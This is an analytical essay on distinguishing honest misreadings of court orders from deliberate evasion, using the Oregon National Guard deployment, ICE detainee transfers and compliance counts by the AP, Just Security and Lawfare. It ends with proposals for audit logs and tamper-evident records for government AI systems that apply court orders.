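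Under the "presumption of regularity", judges traditionally assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless the evidence shows otherwise. Just Security's continually updated study, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), documents cases in which judges have become less willing to make that assumption.

A judge cannot observe a motive directly and has to infer it from facts that people can check. Each of these facts can also have an innocent explanation.

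### What a judge or auditor can check

A judge can usually establish most easily when the agency first raised its doubt. An agency that asks before acting risks being told no, a risk it avoids by raising the doubt only after it is accused. Just Security lists a case in which a judge accused the government of trying to evade an injunction "through post-hoc explanations". But many doubts arise only when someone tries to carry out an order, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. The judge can then look at how soon the agency spoke up after noticing the problem. An early question doesn't prove honesty either. In the Abrego Garcia case, the government complained that the court hadn't clarified "effectuate", even though the judge had already deleted the word.

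A judge can also find out who heard the agency's reading at the time. The lawyers handling the case know what the judge said and will have to defend the reading in court, so an official who believes in it has little reason to hide it from them. On the night of the March 2025 deportation flights, the senior lawyers who advised going ahead did not consult the lawyers handling the case. The innocent explanation is that communication broke down. In January 2026 Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, complained that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had ignored dozens of orders. But he wrote that the government's lawyers had "struggled mightily" to get the orders obeyed without adequate resources, according to Just Security's *Confrontation in Court* (2026). An agency may also keep its reading from the court to protect secret information, although it can usually file the reading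 under seal.

A reading that lets the agency carry on exactly as before is probably wrong, because judges rarely issue orders that change nothing. In 2025 Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster funds depend on a state's cooperation with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overrode the injunction. Smith called this "ham-handed" and thought the department was trying to "bully the states" (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). A state still had to accept in advance the term Smith had blocked, although the department could have argued that a dormant condition imposes nothing and only protects its position on appeal. Some orders do have almost no effect, however, because the judge drafted them badly or the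 agency was already complying.

Another check is whether the agency would accept its own reading if the parties were swapped. Suppose the judge in the clinic case later ordered that "grantees shall return any overpayment within 30 days". If the agency demanded money from all 400 clinics under that order, it could hardly maintain that "grantees" meant only thirty of them when it was the one paying. This check needs care because courts resolve doubts in favour of whoever faces punishment. A government lawyer at a contempt hearing may properly argue for the narrowest reading, even though the same lawyer would object if the other side did so. The agency's conduct at the time is therefore better evidence than its lawyers' later arguments.

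Finally, the judge can ask whether the agency pursued the blocked result by other means, which would show that it understood what the judge had stopped. But a party that loses in court may still pursue the same goal lawfully, and a government that replaces a defective policy with a better one is doing what it should. It therefore helps to ask whether the new approach fixes the fault that the judge found in the old one.

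### The Oregon National Guard orders

On September 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum taking 200 members of Oregon's National Guard into federal service for 60 days. The government wanted them in Portland, where people were protesting outside an ICE building. Federal law allows this if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if the president can't enforce the law with regular forces. Oregon and Portland sued. On October 4, Judge Karin Immergut found that the protests were small and that federal officers could handle them, so conditions in Portland probably didn't meet the statute's requirements. She signed a restraining order at 3:40 p.m.

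The order barred the government from implementing the September 28 memorandum, which covered only Oregon's Guard. Early the next morning, about 101 members of California's National Guard landed in Oregon, and 99 more were due later that day, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Oregon v. Trump*. The government had taken these troops into federal service earlier, for unrest in Los Angeles. The two groups would have totaled 200, the same number that Immergut had just blocked. According to the state's own account, Oregon Department of Justice's *Judge Blocks Any National Guard from Being Deployed to Oregon*, the California deployment came less than 12 hours after the first order, and the government then tried to send troops from Texas.

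Oregon and Portland, now joined by California, went back to court that Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that at a 7 p.m. telephone hearing, Immergut asked the government's lawyer, "Aren't defendants simply circumventing my order?" Immergut's (2025) *Second Temporary Restraining Order*, issued that evening, barred "deploying federalized members of the National Guard in Oregon", whichever state they came from.

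The government had a respectable argument that the first order didn't cover the California troops, because the order named one memorandum and those troops weren't serving under it. The plaintiffs seem to have seen this problem. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Motion for a Second Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) asked Immergut, as an alternative, to modify the first order to cover troops moved from elsewhere. That request is only weak evidence that the first order didn't already cover them, since careful lawyers ask for alternatives even when they expect to win outright.

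The government does much worse on whether the new route fixed the problem Immergut had found. She had objected to the reasons for sending any federalized Guard to Portland, and nothing about Portland had changed overnight. Replacing Oregonians with Californians did remove one of her concerns, that the president had taken Oregon's Guard away from its governor. But it created a similar one, because another state's soldiers were now in Oregon without its consent.

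The other checks support the same conclusion. The government appealed on October 4, so its lawyers had read the order that day. The docket shows no question to Immergut between that appeal and Oregon's new complaint, and the plaintiffs, not the government, brought the California deployment before the court. The government's reading left the order some formal effect, since Oregon's Guard would stay home, but the order would have changed nothing in Portland, because 200 federalized troops would still have arrived.

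Transferring the California troops was probably evasion, because it came a few hours after the restraining order and involved the same number of troops as the blocked deployment. The best innocent explanation is that these troops were already in federal service. In June 2025 an appeals panel had let the president keep them while the Los Angeles case continued, so an official could have thought that moving them was an ordinary military decision. That would explain a transfer planned weeks earlier, but it doesn't explain the timing and size of this one well. Even if the transfer was evasion, the wording of the first order might have protected the government from contempt.

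Just Security counts the episode as noncompliance and quotes Immergut's phrase "apparent violation", but notes that she made no contempt finding. Her second, broader order was a sensible response because it stopped the deployment at once without requiring her to decide what anyone had intended.

The later appeals were mostly about whether the president could call up the Guard at all:

- On October 8, the Ninth Circuit suspended the first order, so the Oregon troops stayed in federal service. They still couldn't deploy, because the government hadn't appealed the second order.
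- On October 20, a panel held that the president had probably acted lawfully. Eight days later the full court threw out that ruling and took the case.
- On November 2, after a three-day trial, Immergut issued a preliminary injunction. It also covered any memorandum sending another state's Guard to Oregon on the same grounds, as Immergut (2025), in *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, set out. She made the ban permanent on November 7.
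- President Trump announced on December 31 that he was withdrawing the Guard from Portland, Chicago and Los Angeles. In January 2026 the government dropped its request to suspend the permanent injunction.
- In October 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an injunction against the Los Angeles deployment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

None of these rulings changes the judgment about October 5. If the October 20 ruling had stood, the first order would probably have been a mistake, but the government had to obey it until a court suspended it. The Los Angeles ruling favors the other side, but officials in October 2025 couldn't have known about it.

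Immergut's November wording is a useful model for judges who expect an agency to look for a way around the order. It blocks specific memoranda, identified by date, and any others that rest on the same justification. That is narrower than banning a result and harder to evade than banning one document. An AI system that approved troop movements by checking each one against the memorandum named in the first order would have cleared the California flights. Under the November wording, it would have had to compare the reasons for the two deployments.

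The second birthright citizenship order is a closer case than Oregon, because the government at least offered new legal grounds and published them before any agency acted. A dispute over school grants is closer still. In December 2025 Judge Kymberly Evanson permanently blocked the Education Department from discontinuing grants that paid for school psychologists and social workers. The department at first released only six months of funding, which sixteen states called an end run. Its lawyers replied that the department wanted to see whether schools were meeting performance goals, and that the injunction didn't mention a six-month limit. Thanawala reported in May 2026 that Evanson had not yet ruled.

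Funders normally check on progress. An auditor could look at whether the department imposed the same limit on programs it liked and whether it had considered the limit before it lost in court. The schools couldn't wait for an answer, and some had already issued layoff notices.

### One mistake or many

On January 26, 2026, Judge Michael Farbiarz ordered ICE not to move detainee Baljinder Kumar out of New Jersey. ICE moved him to Texas. The government called the transfer "inadvertent", but Farbiarz identified 17 similar violations in the district since December, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*.

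After seventeen earlier violations, another is unlikely to be an isolated slip. A broken system for passing on orders would also cause repeated violations, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone meant to defy the court. The judge can then ask what the agency did after the first few failures. An agency that knows its notices aren't reaching the people who move detainees, and doesn't fix the process, has chosen to risk violating the next order.

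The same logic applies to the other signs, and a little arithmetic shows why one is seldom enough. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that one misreading in ten is evasion. Suppose also that a given sign appears in 80 percent of evasions and 20 percent of honest mistakes. Each sign then multiplies the odds of evasion by four:

| Signs present | Odds of evasion | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|
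| None checked yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% |

These numbers are invented, and real signs tend to occur together. An official who avoids the lawyers on the case is also unlikely to tell the court, so finding both is weaker evidence of evasion than the table implies. The auditor should also lower the odds of evasion when a sign is missing, such as when the agency asked the judge before acting.

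Court records are also biased because plaintiffs complain when an agency does less than an order requires but have no reason to complain when it does more. A judge who sees eighteen mistakes that all favour the agency may be seeing only part of a more balanced set, and only the agency's own records could show the other mistakes.

### Counting noncompliance

Three organizations have counted how often judges say the second Trump administration has disobeyed them. They used different methods, and their totals can't be added together.

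Thanawala, reporting for the Associated Press, reviewed hundreds of pages of court records from the administration's first 15 months. In at least 31 lawsuits over policy changes and similar actions, district judges had ruled that the administration was violating an order, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had at least temporarily blocked the administration. In four more cases, judges criticized the government's response without clearly finding a violation in writing. The AP's count of 31 excludes these four cases and more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration cases.

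Just Security's study grew from 16 cases in September 2025 to 34 by March 2026. Its latest version, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026), came out in October. The study is broader than the AP's because it includes cases in which a judge voiced serious concern about compliance without finding a violation, as well as broken settlement agreements and ignored orders to produce evidence.

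The legal publication Lawfare counts only immigration habeas cases, in which detainees ask a judge to rule that the government is holding them unlawfully. In April 2026, Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, described using Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched federal dockets. People then checked each case and included it only if a judge had found a violation. Pompilio (2026), in *1,444 Cases*, reported that the total had reached 1,444 by December 7. Some of that rise comes from better searching, since at least 56 cases turned up within four days of the first list.

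| Count | Total | What puts a case on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, May 2026 | 31 lawsuits | A judge ruled that the administration was violating an order in a policy case |
| Just Security, March 2026 | 34 cases | A judge found noncompliance or expressed concern about it |
| Lawfare, December 2026 | 1,444 habeas cases | A judge found that the government had not fully followed a specific order |

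*Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counted 100,793 immigration habeas cases between January 2025 and December 1, 2026. Lawfare's cases are about 1.4 percent of them. That percentage isn't a violation rate, because many petitions never led to an order that the government could violate, and some violations never appeared on the docket. When Farbiarz made the government report its own failures in New Jersey, it listed more than 50, and another judge later called that list incomplete.

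The violations also vary widely in seriousness. The most common in the first 300 cases was a failure to file something, which Pompilio and Wittes found in 143 of them. Some of those filings were an hour or a day late. In 110 cases the government didn't release a detainee on time, and in eight it deported someone despite an order not to.

### The administration's reply

White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson told the AP that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". In court, Justice Department lawyers have generally denied violating orders. They have argued about the meaning of words, cited favourable appeals rulings and said the conduct fell outside an order's scope. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing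 and winning".

The record on appeal partly supports this reply. In 15 of the AP's 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the noncompliance, or did both. The administration had also backed down in about a third of the 31. But winning on appeal doesn't show that the government had complied with the trial judge's order. The word "lawful" in Jackson's statement would matter a great deal if it meant that the White House decides which rulings are lawful. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in June 2025, made the opposite complaint to Chamberlain's, that the Supreme Court was rewarding noncompliance by granting the government relief.

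The judges' politics might also help explain these rulings. Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges who found violations in the AP's cases, and Republican presidents appointed seven. That imbalance might instead reflect where plaintiffs chose to sue, and seven Republican appointees are too many for politics to be the whole explanation.

### Clear orders and unclear ones

None of these counts separates unclear orders from clear ones, so they are poor evidence of how often officials honestly misread an order. Lawfare's tracker comes closest because it includes only cases in which a court ordered "something specific", according to Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*. Many of those orders left nothing to interpret. In one Minnesota case, a judge barred ICE at 10:06 a.m. from moving a detainee out of the state, and ICE moved the detainee at 2:10 p.m.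 The government has attributed such failures to administrative errors, missing notice and miscommunication between its lawyers and ICE. Those are failures to carry out an order, and better interpretation wouldn't have prevented them.

How quickly an agency complies under pressure can also show that it understood an order. In January 2026 Schiltz told ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in person and explain why the agency was still holding a man the court had ordered it to release. The government released the man within hours. Schiltz cancelled the hearing but attached a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases that month. Just Security concedes that Lyons may have found it easier to release one man than to travel to Minneapolis, but even so, the agency did not need the order explained before it complied.

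The policy cases on the AP and Just Security lists involve far more argument about wording. They range from the Oregon deployment to readings that judges thought nobody could honestly hold. Judge Jamal Whitehead, for example, accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court's order about refugees. Researchers could sort these cases by also recording whether the order covered the conduct on every reasonable reading and whether the government asked before it acted. Two people would need to code each case separately, because deciding which readings are reasonable also requires interpretation.

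The historical baseline for compliance is rough. Scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations in a full term of other recent presidents, but that estimate rests on memory. Parrillo's 2018 survey of thousands of opinions and many case files is more systematic. He found that the federal government's compliance was imperfect long before 2025, especially when a court ordered an agency to do something rather than to stop. He also argued that a contempt finding has some force even without a fine or jail term, because officials and their lawyers consider it shameful.

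If shame is much of the reason officials obey court orders, it matters whether a judge can tell an honest mistake from evasion. A finding that treats the two alike will shame people who did nothing dishonourable, and after enough such findings officials will stop being ashamed of them. Shame also depends on identifying who was responsible, and Pompilio and Wittes note that in most of their cases nobody did. An AI system can't feel ashamed, so an agency that lets one apply court orders needs records of who configured it.

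### What a government AI system should record

A simple record can settle much of a dispute about timing. Besides sending the California troops, the government deployed some Oregon Guard members in Portland. OPB's *Federal judge permanently blocks Trump from deploying National Guard to Portland* (2025) reports that, according to emails from the trial, a small group was ordered to the ICE building on the morning of October 4, before Immergut ruled. According to the Portland Mercury, troops were there from about 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., after the order. A Justice Department lawyer told Immergut that the deployment had already started and that the government "quickly pulled back". If those times are right, the troops were on the ground more than seven hours after she signed the order. Whether that was an honest delay depends largely on when the order reached their commanders.

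Lawfare has the same problem with detainee transfers. It found 49 transfers out of a district despite a court order, but the docket doesn't always show whether the transfer or the order came first. Its tracker counts a transfer as a violation unless the order clearly came later. An agency with reliable time records could show that some of those transfers came before the order.

For the clinics' payment system, a useful log would contain the following:

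| Record | Clinic example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| The order's exact text, its status, and when the system received it | Friday's order, in force, received at 9:52 p.m. | Whether the agency acted before or after it had notice |
| Every reading considered, with the system's estimate for each | All 400 clinics, 65%; the thirty that sued, 35% | Whether the agency acted on a reading that its own system thought less likely |
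| Advice received, with the name, time and recommended reading | An agency lawyer chose the thirty on Saturday at 10:15 a.m. | Whether the lawyers on the case and the judge heard the same reading |
| The question sent, its original wording and any edits | "All 400 clinics?", which counsel changed on Monday | Whether anyone raised the doubt before acting, or made it vaguer |
| Each payment and change of settings, with the time and the person responsible | Someone tightened the duplicate-invoice check on Tuesday | Whether the agency brought the freeze back by another route |
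| The model version, its instructions and the files it used | The system exactly as it stood on Saturday | Whether it reads the order the same way when the agency's interest is reversed |

The last row lets an auditor rerun Saturday's decision several times with the agency's interest reversed, which no judge can do with a human lawyer. The system's written reasons are weaker evidence, since they may not be what produced the decision. Vendors retire old models, so the agency's contract should require the vendor to keep the version it used available until the lawsuit is over.

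A log is only useful if nobody can secretly change it. One common method gives each entry a short code that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry, its code no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's code. An insider could recompute every later code, so the agency should send the newest one each day to its inspector general or the court. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it can be used to detect later changes to them. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge presume that the evidence was unfavourable.

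Legal advice is harder to handle because the agency can usually keep it confidential, as the government did with the advice Noem received. The log could keep the advice in a sealed field and show the name, the time and the resulting instruction to the system in an open one. The instruction is agency conduct, and having a lawyer enter it doesn't make it confidential, though the government might argue that it reveals the advice. A judge who needs to see the advice can first review it in private.

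The most serious objection is that people who know about a log will work around it. A lawyer may telephone instead of writing, and an official may learn to ask the court a harmless question before every doubtful act. Lawyers may also give less candid advice if they worry that a judge will later read their first thoughts. The agency can reduce that harm by recording the advice that someone acted on and leaving out drafts. It can't stop the telephone calls, but it can require anyone who changes how the system applies an order to enter a name and a reason, so that a change prompted by a call is recorded before it affects a payment.
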